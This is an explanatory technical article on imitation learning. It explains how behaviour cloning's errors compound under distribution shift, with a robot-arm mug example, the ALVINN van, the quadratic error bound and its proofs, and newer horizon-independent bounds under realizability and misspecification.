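# Distribution shift and compounding errors in imitation learning from biased demonstrations

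## What is imitation learning, and how can its training data differ from what it meets in use?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from recordings of a person or another system performing it. People use it because many tasks are easier to show than to specify. For example, a driver can keep a car in its lane without being able to write down a rule for converting the view of the road into a steering angle. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) presents learning from a teacher as a way to automate such tasks. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen et al., 2018) surveys applications that include acrobatic model helicopters, robots that tie knots, and the first training stage of AlphaGo, the program that beat a human master at Go. Developers also use a version of imitation learning when they fine-tune language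 models on written examples of good answers.

Researchers noticed a weakness in imitation learning almost at once. The recordings cover the situations the teacher got into, under the conditions at the time, but the trained system has to handle the situations it gets into itself, which can be quite different.

### Policies, demonstrations and the cloning loss

Suppose someone tells a robot arm on a kitchen counter to put the mug on the shelf. Ten times a second, the arm's software receives an *observation* $o$, which consists of the image from a camera above the arm and the angles of the arm's joints. It also has the *instruction* $\ell$, the sentence the person spoke. It then outputs an *action* $a$, a small movement of the arm or gripper. The rule that maps observation and instruction to action is the *policy* $\pi$. Most learned policies are probabilistic, so $\pi(a \mid o, \ell)$ is the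 probability of action $a$ given that observation and instruction. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network with many adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$.

The *horizon* $T$ is the number of steps in the task. If moving the mug takes twenty seconds, $T$ is 200. A *trajectory* is the sequence $o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, o_T, a_T$ from one complete attempt. Theoretical work often replaces the observation with the *state*, which is the full condition of the world at that moment. A real robot has less information, since a camera image doesn't directly show the mug's weight or what is behind it.

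The recordings come from a *demonstrator*, whose policy is written $\pi^E$. The demonstrator is often a person who steers the arm by remote control (teleoperation), but it can also be a scripted controller or another trained policy (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*). The E stands for "expert", the customary term, although the method does not check whether the demonstrator is good at the task.

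The simplest way to learn from such recordings is *behaviour cloning*. It treats every recorded step as an exercise with a known answer: given this observation and this instruction, the demonstrator did that. Suppose there are $N$ demonstrations. The probability that the policy assigns to all the recorded actions together is the product of its probabilities for each of them. A product of thousands of small numbers is awkward to compute with, so one takes the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and changes the sign so that smaller is better:

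$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \pi_\theta\!\left(a_t^{i} \mid o_t^{i}, \ell^{i}\right)$$

This is the cloning loss. A recorded action adds about 0.1 to the sum if the policy gave it probability 0.9, and about 4.6 if the policy gave it probability 0.01, so training corrects the policy most strongly where it gave the demonstrator's action a very low probability. The training program repeatedly adjusts $\theta$ to lower $L$, which produces the learned policy $\hat{\pi}$. For continuous actions, such as a joint speed, developers often use the squared distance between the predicted and recorded actions. This is the same loss, up to constants, if the policy's output is a normal distribution of fixed width centered on its prediction.

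Every observation in this sum comes from a recording, so the loss does not depend on what the policy's own actions would have led to. For example, even if the policy would have chosen a different action at step 40, the loss for step 41 uses the image recorded after the demonstrator's action.

### Policies that take instructions

Many early systems learned a single task and needed no instruction. A language-conditioned policy, $\pi(a \mid o, \ell)$, can in principle perform many tasks in the same scene, with the instruction $\ell$ specifying which task to perform. The dominant design today is the *vision-language-action model*, or VLA. Developers take a network already trained on images and text from the web and fine-tune it to output robot actions, as Kadam and Parsa (2026) describe in *Vision-Language-Action Models*. The term dates from 2023 and a model called RT-2. Most recent VLAs have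 between three and seven billion parameters, and their robot training data can total 10,000 hours of teleoperation or more.

Despite their size, these models learn to act mainly by the procedure above. *RL$^2$-VLA* (2026) gives the typical training objective as maximising the log-probability of the demonstrated actions given the observation and instruction, which is the cloning loss with its sign reversed. A VLA usually predicts a short run of future actions at a time, though, instead of a single one. Some recent systems add a reinforcement learning phase, in which the robot improves from the outcomes of its own attempts.

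During a task, the observation given to such a policy changes at every step, partly because of what the robot does. The instruction, which Osa and colleagues would count as part of the task's "context", normally stays fixed, and the robot's actions cannot change it.

### Why this is not ordinary supervised learning

Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning, the standard method of fitting a model to labelled examples. Supervised learning assumes that the examples in training and in use are drawn independently from the same source. For example, if a program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs mislabels one photograph, the next is no harder to classify than it would have been anyway. When the assumption holds, a low error on held-out data (examples kept back from training) is good evidence of a low error in use.

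A policy's actions help determine its next observations, so the observations it meets in use can differ from those in its training data. Let $d(\pi)$ be the distribution of observations that arise when policy $\pi$ is in control. Training keeps the error low on $d(\pi^E)$, where $\pi^E$ is the demonstrator's policy, but performance in use depends on the error on $d(\hat{\pi})$, where $\hat{\pi}$ is the learned policy. The two distributions match only if the policies act alike. Training on $d(\hat{\pi})$ instead would be circular, because collecting examples from it requires already having a $\hat{\pi}$ to run.

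Bagnell illustrates the consequence with a car in a video game. A person drives laps, and a simple linear model learns to map screenshots to steering angles. When the model drives, it leaves the road three or four times per lap. Sooner or later it steers slightly differently from the person, which puts the car off-centre. The screen then looks unlike most of the training images, so another error becomes more likely. This happens even though a linear model is adequate for the task and its error on held-out screenshots is close to its training error, and more data from the same driver does not fix it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) starts from the result that, in the worst case, the expected number of mistakes over a task grows with the square of its length.

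*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two routes by which a policy's actions can affect its later inputs. The first is through the world, as when a robot arm pushes a mug and the next image shows the mug somewhere else. The second is direct, and occurs when designers give the policy its own previous actions as an input, for instance to make its movements smoother. A language model is an extreme case of the direct route, because each word it produces becomes part of its input for the next.

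Roboticists ran into this difficulty early. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University published *ALVINN*, which describes a small network of the same name (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) that steered a converted Chevrolet van. The first version learned from 1,200 computer-generated road scenes rather than from a human driver. The scenes showed the road from many positions, and after training on them the network drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wooded area. Pomerleau wanted to move on to training with real driving, but warned that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network would also need to learn how to return to the centre of the road after a mistake.

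Pomerleau describes the follow-up in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. It used a human driver and ran into this problem, because someone who drives well stays in the middle of the road and never demonstrates a recovery. Pomerleau therefore used software to create the missing views. For each camera image, the software produced 14 more, shifted by up to 1.25 metres and rotated by up to 6 degrees, as if the van had strayed. It also altered the steering direction for each view to bring the van back towards the point the driver had been heading for. With these additions, about five minutes of human driving was enough to train a network for a given type of road, and the van could then travel at its top speed of 20 miles per hour.

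Pomerleau's fix depended on two features of road-following. The camera's position relative to the ground was known, so simple geometry could predict the image from a displaced van, and a simple steering model could supply the right correction. No comparable formula exists for a robot arm that has just knocked over a mug. A more general remedy is to let the learned policy act and have the expert label the situations it reaches with the correct action, as in Ross and colleagues' DAgger algorithm.

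### Three ways for training and use to differ

Suppose a teleoperator has recorded 200 demonstrations of the arm putting the mug on the shelf, and the cloned policy predicts the actions in held-out recordings almost perfectly. The policy may still fail in the kitchen, for three separate reasons.

The policy may drift from the demonstrations. Suppose the gripper closes a centimetre too far to the left and tips the mug over, so the next image shows a mug on its side. The teleoperator never knocked the mug over, so no recording contains such an image and nothing in training determined what the policy should do there. A less obvious error is the missed grasp, which Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, use as a running example: the gripper closes without securing the cup. In the recordings, lifting always follows closing, so a policy that copies them faithfully may raise an empty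 gripper to the shelf, open it, and withdraw. This is *policy-induced shift*, a difference in inputs caused by the learned policy's own actions.

The kitchen or the wording of the instruction may also change. Someone bumps the camera, replaces the white shelf with a dark one, or says "stow the cup up there" when every recording carried the same sentence about the mug and the shelf. This is *external shift*. It can be present before the arm has moved, and even a policy that never made a mistake in the old kitchen is exposed to it. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some VLAs with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. A change of wording may ask for the same motion in new words, as "stow the cup up there" does, or use nearly the old words to ask for a motion that nobody demonstrated, as in "put the mug under the shelf".

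ALVINN is an early real case of external shift. Pomerleau trained one network on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side. The network drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side when the van went back the other way. Inspection showed that it had formed only weak detectors for the road itself and relied heavily on the ditch, which was on the left on the way back.

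Finally, the recordings themselves may show the wrong behaviour. Suppose the teleoperator was in a hurry and left every mug with its base jutting over the edge of the shelf. A robot that copies this perfectly, in an unchanged kitchen and under the familiar instruction, will also leave mugs jutting over the edge, and occasionally one will fall. Santana mentions less dramatic flaws, such as overshot turns, hesitation and jerky movements caused by coarse controls, and points out that even imitating them perfectly can degrade performance. Osa and colleagues add that recordings contain motions that were never part of the task and that the learner should not copy.

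Santana lists imperfect demonstrations among the causes of covariate shift, a common name for a change in the distribution of inputs. There is a good case for treating the two as separate problems. In the example of the jutting mug, the inputs in training and in use may match exactly, and the learned policy may agree with the demonstrator at every step, but the demonstrator did not do what the owner of the kitchen wanted. More demonstrations from the same hurried teleoperator would only reinforce the habit.

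The three problems differ in what happens if the teleoperator controls the robot again from the first step. The drift disappears, because the teleoperator's own actions again produce the situations. The camera is still bumped out of place, although a person may cope with that better than the network does. The mug still ends up on the edge. If $d(\pi, W)$ is the distribution of observations when policy $\pi$ acts in world $W$, training draws on $d(\pi^E, W)$, where $\pi^E$ is the teleoperator's policy, and use draws on $d(\hat{\pi}, W')$, where $\hat{\pi}$ is the learned policy. Policy-induced shift comes from the change of policy, and external shift comes from changes in the world or in the instructions people give. A flaw in $\pi^E$ can leave both distributions unchanged.

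Error on held-out demonstrations does not reflect any of the three, because the observations are ones the demonstrator reached, in the kitchen as it was during recording, and the demonstrator's action counts as correct by definition.

In practice, these differences rarely occur one at a time. A bumped camera can put the first grasp off by a centimetre, and the arm is then in a situation caused partly by its own error. The demonstrator's habits also matter, even harmless ones. If a teleoperator always approaches the mug from the right, at the same height, and never fumbles, the recordings cover only a narrow range of possible situations, so a smaller error can take the arm outside that range.

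## How does a small error at each step become a large error over a whole task?

Suppose the mug policy picks the teleoperator's action in 99.9% of the situations in held-out recordings. At that rate, it would take about one wrong action in a task of 1,000 steps. The damage depends on what that action leads to. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the excess cost of a cloned policy can grow with the square of the task's length. Lecturers still give this as the standard reason why cloning fails, as in a spring 2026 course at the University of Washington.

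### The bound and its proof

Let every step carry a cost between 0 and 1, for example 0 while the task is on course and 1 while it is not. $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost over $T$ steps when policy $\pi$ is in control. The per-step error $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the learned policy $\hat{\pi}$ and the demonstrator $\pi^E$ choose different actions in a situation the demonstrator has reached, averaged over the $T$ steps. Assume for now that the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation. Then, in the form that Ross and colleagues give,

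$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^E) + \varepsilon T^2$$

This proof follows Syed and Schapire's reasoning in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*. The teleoperator controls the arm, and at each step the learned policy also chooses an action, which the arm does not carry out. At step $t$ the two choices differ with probability $\varepsilon_t$. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances (the union bound). So the chance that the choices differ at least once during the task is at most $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_T = \varepsilon T$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average of the $\varepsilon_t$.

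If the choices never differ, the run would have gone the same way with the learned policy in control, so the excess cost is zero. If they do differ, the excess is at most $T$, reached when every step costs the learned policy 1 and the demonstrator 0. This bound requires no assumption about what the learned policy would have done next. The expected excess is therefore at most $\varepsilon T \times T = \varepsilon T^2$.

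The limit includes $T^2$ because a mistake can happen at any of the $T$ steps and can spoil all the steps that follow. The total loss over a run cannot exceed $T$, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives the limit as the smaller of $T$ and $\varepsilon T^2$, up to a constant factor.

### A mistake with no way back

Suppose that any wrong action knocks the mug off the counter and breaks it. The step with the mistake costs 1, and so does every step after it. While the mug is intact, the arm is in situations that the teleoperator also reached, so it makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. It gets through $t$ steps without a mistake with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^t$. Step $t$ therefore has an expected cost of $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$, and the whole task costs

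$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right] = T - \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^T\right)}{\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the expected cost is 0.001 at step 1, 0.049 at step 50 and 0.095 at step 100, and the total is about 4.9. If each mistake affected only the step where it occurred, the total would be $\varepsilon T = 0.1$. For $T = 1{,}000$, the expected cost of the last step is 0.63 and the total is about 368, compared with $\varepsilon T = 1$. Making the task ten times as long therefore makes the total expected cost about 75 times as high.

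Individual runs vary widely around these averages. With $T = 100$, about nine runs in ten have no errors, and the others have errors on about half their steps on average.

| Steps $T$ | Each mistake costs one step, $\varepsilon T$ | No way back, exact sum | Estimate $\varepsilon T^2/2$ | Smaller of $T$ and $\varepsilon T^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 5 | 10 |
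| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9,001 | 50,000 | 10,000 |

When $\varepsilon t$ is small, $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$ is close to $\varepsilon t$, and adding up $\varepsilon t$ over all the steps gives roughly $\varepsilon T^2/2$. This estimate is close for 100 steps but more than a third too high for 1,000, because the mug can only break once and the estimate counts second and third mistakes as further damage. The largest term it leaves out is $\varepsilon^2T^3/6$, which is a fraction $\varepsilon T/3$ of the estimate, or about 3% when $\varepsilon T = 0.1$ and a third when $\varepsilon T = 1$.

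For much longer tasks, the exact cost approaches $T - 1/\varepsilon$, because the arm works for about 1,000 steps on average and fails for the rest. The cost then grows linearly again, but only because the arm fails for almost the whole task.

### Why early mistakes cost more

While $\varepsilon T$ is small, the broken mug costs only about half of what the bound allows. A second proof, by Rajaraman and colleagues, explains the gap. Imagine that the teleoperator controls the arm for the first part of the task and then hands over to the learned policy. Moving the handover one step earlier, from just after step $t$ to just before it, changes only who chooses the action at step $t$. The choices differ with probability $\varepsilon_t$, and a difference can spoil at most the $T-t+1$ steps that remain. Adding up these changes, from a handover at the very end to one at the very start, gives

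$$J(\hat{\pi}) - J(\pi^E) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)$$

If the errors are spread evenly, the right-hand side is $\varepsilon T(T+1)/2$. If they all fall on the first step, it is $\varepsilon T^2$.

Janson (2024), in *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning*, gives an example with three states in which all the error occurs at the first step. From the starting state, the correct action leads to a good state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the wrong action leads to a bad state that gives no reward. The learned policy acts perfectly in the good state but chooses the wrong action at the first step with probability $\varepsilon T$, so its error averaged over the task's $T$ steps is $\varepsilon$. Its expected loss is $\varepsilon T(T-1)$. For $T = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the loss is 9.9, just under the bound of 10.

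In the bad state, the policy keeps choosing an action that the demonstrator would not choose. These errors don't add to $\varepsilon$, because the demonstrator never enters that state. If the policy never learned which action leads out, the worst case can therefore happen even without irreversible damage such as a broken mug.

Ross and Bagnell's example reaches the bound exactly. Ross and colleagues give the cloned policy's cost in this example as $(1-\varepsilon T)J(\pi^E) + \varepsilon T^2$, which equals $\varepsilon T^2$ if the demonstrator's cost is zero. So nobody can prove a smaller general bound from $\varepsilon$ and $T$ without a further assumption about the task, the demonstrations or the learner.

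### Returning to the path

One such assumption is that the arm can recover. Suppose a wrong action sends the gripper off course, and the arm needs $k$ steps, counting the mistake itself, to get back to the kind of situation the recordings cover. Each of those steps adds 1 to the total loss. Step $t$ adds to the loss only if the arm made a mistake within the last $k$ steps, and the probability of that is at most $k\varepsilon$, however large $t$ is. If the arm cannot recover, a mistake at any earlier step is enough to add loss at step $t$, so the probability keeps rising with $t$.

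The expected cost of the whole task is then at most $k\varepsilon T$, which grows in proportion to the task's length, $T$. Suppose $k = 10$, which is one second for this arm, and $\varepsilon = 0.001$. The expected cost is then at most 1 for 100 steps and at most 10 for 1,000 steps, compared with 4.9 and 368 in the case where the mug breaks.

To guarantee an expected excess cost of at most 1 over 1,000 steps, the general bound requires an error rate of one in a million. If recovery takes ten steps, an error rate of one in ten thousand is enough.

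Bagnell therefore recommends reading $T$ in the bound as an effective horizon, the time over which one mistake can affect what follows, which can be far shorter than the whole task. A car may make thousands of steering decisions on a lap, but if it returns to the middle of the road within a second of each bad one, the lap behaves like many short tasks in a row.

The return has to be quick, though. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006) from sequence prediction, in which a program predicts each output from the one before. They give the expected number of mistakes as

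$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

This is the expected number of wrong outputs if one error makes every later output wrong until a second error happens to reverse it. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, it is 4.7 for 100 steps and 284 for 1,000. The first figure is almost as high as for the broken mug because the second error comes, on average, 1,000 steps after the first. In very long sequences, about half of the outputs are wrong.

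Sometimes the physical set-up corrects the arm's error. For example, a gripper with wide fingers may centre a mug that it approached slightly off line. Otherwise the policy must learn to recover from mistakes, which it can do from artificial examples like Pomerleau's or from an expert's corrections during training.

Ordinary demonstrations may be enough if they are varied. Spencer and colleagues analyse the case where the learned policy visits no situation more than $C$ times as often as the demonstrator did. For instance, if the mug is on its side in 1 in 200 recorded situations and in 1 in 50 of those the policy meets, $C$ must be at least 4. With this limit, the policy's error rate on its own situations is at most $C\varepsilon$, so it makes at most $C\varepsilon T$ mistakes on average. If the demonstrator could also have limited the damage from any one mistake to a fixed amount, the excess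 cost grows linearly with $T$ as long as $C$ stays the same. In the broken mug example, $C$ is infinite because no recording contains that situation.

### What the bound does not claim

The quadratic bound is an upper limit over all possible tasks. Many real tasks are far from the worst case, so a particular robot's losses may grow more slowly. Spencer and colleagues found that plain behaviour cloning did very well on common imitation learning benchmarks. They concluded that those benchmarks were too easy to show the compounding that roboticists see in self-driving cars.

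The bound also measures loss relative to the demonstrator, whose own cost $J(\pi^E)$ appears on the right-hand side, rather than relative to what the robot's owner wanted. A perfect copy of the hurried teleoperator therefore has no excess cost. As Janson notes, the theorem holds even if the demonstrator is not optimal.

$\varepsilon$ also counts harmless disagreements. Suppose the teleoperator picks up the mug by the handle or by the rim, at random, and both work equally well. A policy that always uses the handle will disagree with half of the recorded choices and lose nothing. But if the choices are not equally good, always making the same one can do harm. Syed and Schapire prove a weaker guarantee for the case where the demonstrator may act at random but the learned policy does not. The excess is then at most $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,T^2$ when each step is worth at most 1, so halving this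 bound requires a fourfold reduction in $\varepsilon$. If the demonstrator is close to optimal, they can replace the $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ term with one that is proportional to $\varepsilon$ but grows with the cube of $T$.

The proof also assumes that the teleoperator and the learned policy work in the same kitchen under the same instruction, so the bound covers policy-induced shift but not external shift.

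Finally, the theorem takes $\varepsilon$ as given. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) points out that the argument doesn't involve the number of demonstrations, so the theorem doesn't establish how fast the error grows for a given number of them. Ross and Bagnell's example shows that the bound is tight, because a policy with error $\varepsilon$ can do as badly as the bound allows. But Rajaraman and colleagues observe that behaviour cloning can learn the task in that example from a single demonstration and perform it with no loss, so cloning would not produce such a policy there.

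## Must behaviour cloning's error grow with the square of the task length?

Someone planning a robot project can choose the number of demonstrations, $n$, but not the per-step error $\varepsilon$, and wants to know how far the cloned policy will fall short of the teleoperator. The number of demonstrations affects both $\varepsilon$ and how the mistakes are distributed over attempts, and the two matter equally. In theoretical work from 2020, the shortfall still grew with the square of the task length, $T^2$. Work from 2024 showed that it can grow much more slowly if the learner uses the same rule at every step and the set of policies it searches contains the demonstrator's.

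### A separate rule for every step

Rajaraman and colleagues study small problems with a finite set of states, $S$. They assume nothing about how the demonstrator's action in one state relates to its action in another, or in the same state at a different step. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in a given state at a given step, cloning is like filling in a lookup table. The policy copies the demonstrator's action if the recordings cover that state at step $t$, and has to guess otherwise.

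Mistakes therefore happen only in states that appear in none of the $n$ demonstrations. If the demonstrator reaches a state at step $t$ with probability $p$, the chance that it does so in a new run but in none of the demonstrations is $p(1-p)^n$. This is never more than about $0.37/n$, because common states are usually in the demonstrations already and rare ones are unlikely to come up in the new run. Summing over $|S|$ states gives a per-step error of at most $0.37|S|/n$, and the $\varepsilon T^2$ bound then limits the expected excess cost to $|S|T^2/n$, up to a constant factor.

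Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. In a state missing from the recordings, the learner knows neither what the demonstrator would do nor where each action leads, and one can design a task in which a wrong guess ruins the rest of the run. The limit holds even if the learner can act for itself and query the demonstrator as it does so. It does not hold if the learner knows exactly how actions change the state, as it might with a perfect simulator. For that case, they give an algorithm that performs worse than a deterministic demonstrator by at most about $|S|T^{3/2}/n$.

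The lookup table has a separate entry for every state at every step, so a longer task means more entries to learn. Most robot policies instead use the same network, with the same parameters, to choose the action at every step.

### Counting demonstrations instead of steps

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, replace the table with an arbitrary class of policies $\Pi$, such as all the settings of a neural network. They assume *realizability*, meaning that $\Pi$ contains the demonstrator's policy. They use rewards rather than costs and let $R$ be the largest possible total reward for a run. For example, $R = T$ if the robot earns a point for each good step, and $R = 1$ if it earns only a single point for a mug on the shelf at the end. They measure the size of the class by $\ln|\Pi|$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in it.

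The older analysis goes one step at a time. Cloning achieves a per-step error of about $\ln|\Pi|/n$, and the reasoning behind the $\varepsilon T^2$ bound, with $R$ as the most a mistake can cost, then limits the excess loss to about $RT\ln|\Pi|/n$. For a deterministic demonstrator, Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi^E) - J(\hat{\pi}) \le \frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

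where $J$ is now the expected total reward. The factor of $T$ has gone.

This is easiest to see when every policy in $\Pi$ is deterministic and training finds one that matches every recorded action. A candidate that would disagree with the demonstrator at least once in a fraction $p$ of runs matches all $n$ demonstrations with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$. The chance that any candidate this bad matches every demonstration is at most $|\Pi|e^{-pn}$, which becomes small once $p$ is somewhat larger than $\ln|\Pi|/n$. The number of steps doesn't appear in this bound because a single disagreement anywhere in a demonstration rules a candidate out.

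This argument limits the fraction of runs in which the candidate would disagree with the demonstrator while the demonstrator is in control. The same limit applies when the learned policy is in control, because the two runs are identical up to the first disagreement. A run with a disagreement loses at most $R$, so the expected loss is at most about $R\ln|\Pi|/n$. The argument doesn't assume that the policy can recover from a mistake, so it holds even if the first mistake breaks the mug.

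In a task of 500 steps worth one point each, $T = R = 500$. With a policy class of $\ln|\Pi| = 10$ (about 22,000 policies) and 10,000 demonstrations, both analyses start from $10/10{,}000 = 0.001$, which is $\ln|\Pi|$ divided by the number of demonstrations. The older analysis treats 0.001 as the error rate per step. This allows a mistake in half of all runs, and each such run can lose up to 500 points, so the bound on expected loss is 250 points. The newer analysis treats 0.001 as the share of runs that contain any mistake, so the bound is 0.5 points. Both figures ignore constants. With constants included, Foster and colleagues' bound is about 5.5 points at 95% confidence, or about 1% of the total.

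The older bound is correct, but it allows for a policy that cloning would almost never produce. If a policy made mistakes independently at a rate of one step in 1,000, about 39% of runs would contain at least one, and comparing the policy with 10,000 demonstrations would easily reveal them. A policy that matches all the demonstrations can have a per-step error of 0.001 only if its mistakes are concentrated in very few runs.

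### The role of the logarithmic loss

The general theorem uses the cloning loss, which theorists call the *log loss*. Minimising it is the same as choosing the policy that makes the recorded trajectories, taken whole, most probable. Standard results on maximum likelihood then limit the distance between the trajectories that the two policies produce. Foster and colleagues measure that distance as

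$$D^2(P,Q) = \sum_{\tau}\left(\sqrt{P(\tau)}-\sqrt{Q(\tau)}\right)^2$$

where $P(\tau)$ and $Q(\tau)$ are the probabilities of trajectory $\tau$ under each policy. This is the squared Hellinger distance. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no trajectory in common. With realizability, log-loss cloning gets it down to $2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, and a deterministic demonstrator's advantage is at most $4R$ times the distance, which gives the 8 in the bound.

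Counting wrong actions works as well as the log loss when training ends with none, but training usually stops short of a perfect fit. If a share $e$ of the recorded actions remain wrong, the excess loss can be as high as $RTe$. If instead the log loss stays $e$ above its minimum per demonstration, the excess loss is only about $Re$. Part of this advantage comes from the units, since the first $e$ is an average over steps and the second is a total over a demonstration. The log loss also works for demonstrators who act at random, for whom counting wrong actions makes little sense.

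### Shared and separate parameters

The new bound still contains $\ln|\Pi|$, which can depend on the task's length. If every step has its own independent rule, chosen from a set $\Pi_1$, then $\ln|\Pi| = T\ln|\Pi_1|$, so the bound again includes the extra factor of $T$. Foster and colleagues summarise the rates for deterministic demonstrators as follows, leaving out constants.

| Total reward | Same parameters at every step | Separate parameters for each step |
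|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and $R$ | $R\ln\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ | $TR\ln\lvert\Pi_1\rvert/n$ |
| One point per step ($R=T$) | $T\ln\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ | $T^2\ln\lvert\Pi_1\rvert/n$ |

Rajaraman and colleagues' lookup tables belong in the bottom right cell, so the two papers agree. Foster and colleagues note that virtually all practical work shares parameters across steps, which means the middle column applies to most robots and language models. When each step offers one point, the loss in that column grows in proportion to $T$, but so does the total reward available. The number of demonstrations needed to stay within, say, 1% of the demonstrator's reward therefore does not depend on the length of the task.

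### Experiments with longer and longer tasks

Foster and colleagues tested this on tasks they could lengthen without making them harder. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure earns reward for staying up and moving to the right. They trained an expert by reinforcement learning, recorded it, and trained a clone on the recordings, using a network of the same design with new random parameters. For a given number of demonstrations, the clone's shortfall was about the same at horizons from 50 to 500 steps. In the Atari game BeamRider, with horizons from 50 to 300, the shortfall shrank slightly as the task got longer. They suggest this is because a longer demonstration contains more examples.

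In the text experiment, a small transformer had to close a string of open brackets of three kinds in the right order, which took between 10 and 40 symbols. Here, by contrast, the clone did worse on longer strings when the number of demonstrations was fixed. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert network, which must be more complicated to handle longer strings, so $\ln|\Pi|$ must grow too. As evidence, they show that a rough measure of the expert's complexity, the product of the sizes of its weight matrices, increased with length. In a simple driving game, both that measure and the shortfall rose only slightly with length. The explanation is plausible, but these measurements do not rule out some compounding as well.

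The results in the two control tasks are good evidence for the theory under its own assumptions. The clone had the same architecture as the expert and received the same inputs, so realizability held by design. The experts were deterministic, and the researchers rescaled rewards so that the expert's total was the same at every length. A flat line on that scale means the unscaled loss grows linearly with task length.

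### Demonstrators who act at random

If the demonstrator chooses randomly and the robot can earn a point at every step, the number of demonstrations needed to keep the error fixed can grow with $T^2$. Suppose the first action decides whether every later step earns a point, and the demonstrator picks the good action half the time. In 10,000 demonstrations, the observed share of good choices will typically be off by about half a percentage point. Over 500 steps, a clone that copies the observed share will average about 2.5 points more or less than the demonstrator. Doubling the task length doubles this difference, and halving the difference takes four times as many demonstrations.

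Foster and colleagues' bound for random demonstrators has a leading term of $\sqrt{\sigma^2\ln|\Pi|/n}$, where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the demonstrator's random choices affect the total reward. In the worst case, $\sigma$ is as large as $R$. The 500-step example then gives about 16 points instead of 0.5, and the number of demonstrations needed for a fixed loss grows with $T^2$. They prove that no method can avoid this growth, even with shared parameters. But if a single action changes the expected total reward by at most about one point when the demonstrator chooses every later action, $\sigma^2$ is at most about $T$, and the bound in the example falls to a little over 1 point.

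Rajaraman and colleagues give a faster rate for random demonstrators, about $|S|T^2\ln(n)/n$, but it applies to the average over possible sets of recordings. In the example above, lucky and unlucky errors cancel in that average, but they may not cancel in a single set of recordings.

### When no available policy matches the demonstrator

Realizability is a strong assumption. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives examples where it fails. A human driver can interpret a hand gesture that a car's software cannot recognise, and a humanoid robot's joints do not match a person's. Even two robots of the same model differ through wear and manufacturing flaws. In such cases the policy class is *misspecified*, and no amount of data or computation will remove the gap between its best policy and the demonstrator.

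Cloning may not find the best policy in the class, even with unlimited data. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that the squared Hellinger distance between the cloned policy and the demonstrator can still be about $T$ times that of the best policy.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* where the policy has one parameter, $\theta$, between 0 and 1. The demonstrator writes strings of $T$ bits. In one context out of every $T$, it writes only ones, and in the others it flips a fair coin for each bit. Raising $\theta$ makes the policy write ones much more often in the rare context and very slightly more often elsewhere. With $\theta = 0$, the policy always flips a fair coin, so it is wrong only in the rare context. For $T = 10{,}000$,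 its squared distance from the demonstrator is then at most 0.0002.

But the log loss is lowest at $\theta = 1$. Raising $\theta$ from 0 to 1 reduces the loss on each rare string by about 3,800 units, because the reduction accumulates over 10,000 bits. Averaged over all contexts, this lowers the loss by 0.38, while the common strings add about 0.125. The fitted policy now writes about 25 too many ones in a common string, and its squared distance is about 0.06, some 300 times that of $\theta = 0$. This error arose because cloning traded some accuracy in common contexts for a lower loss in a rare one that it could not match anyway, not because one mistake led to another.

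Rohatgi and colleagues show that a different method can keep the factor constant. It compares each candidate policy with every rival on whole trajectories, using a score that no single improbable trajectory can dominate, but searching over all pairs is impractical for large networks. They also prove that methods which add up a separate loss for each step can't avoid a factor of about $T$ when the steps have separate parameters. But in their example the best policy's squared distance is only $2^{-T}$, so even $T$ times that is negligible for a long task.

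For a simple class of models that output bits and share parameters, Jiang and colleagues give a fast algorithm whose factor is at most about $\sqrt{T}$. They also prove, under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly, that no fast algorithm restricted to policies in the class can do better for models of every size.

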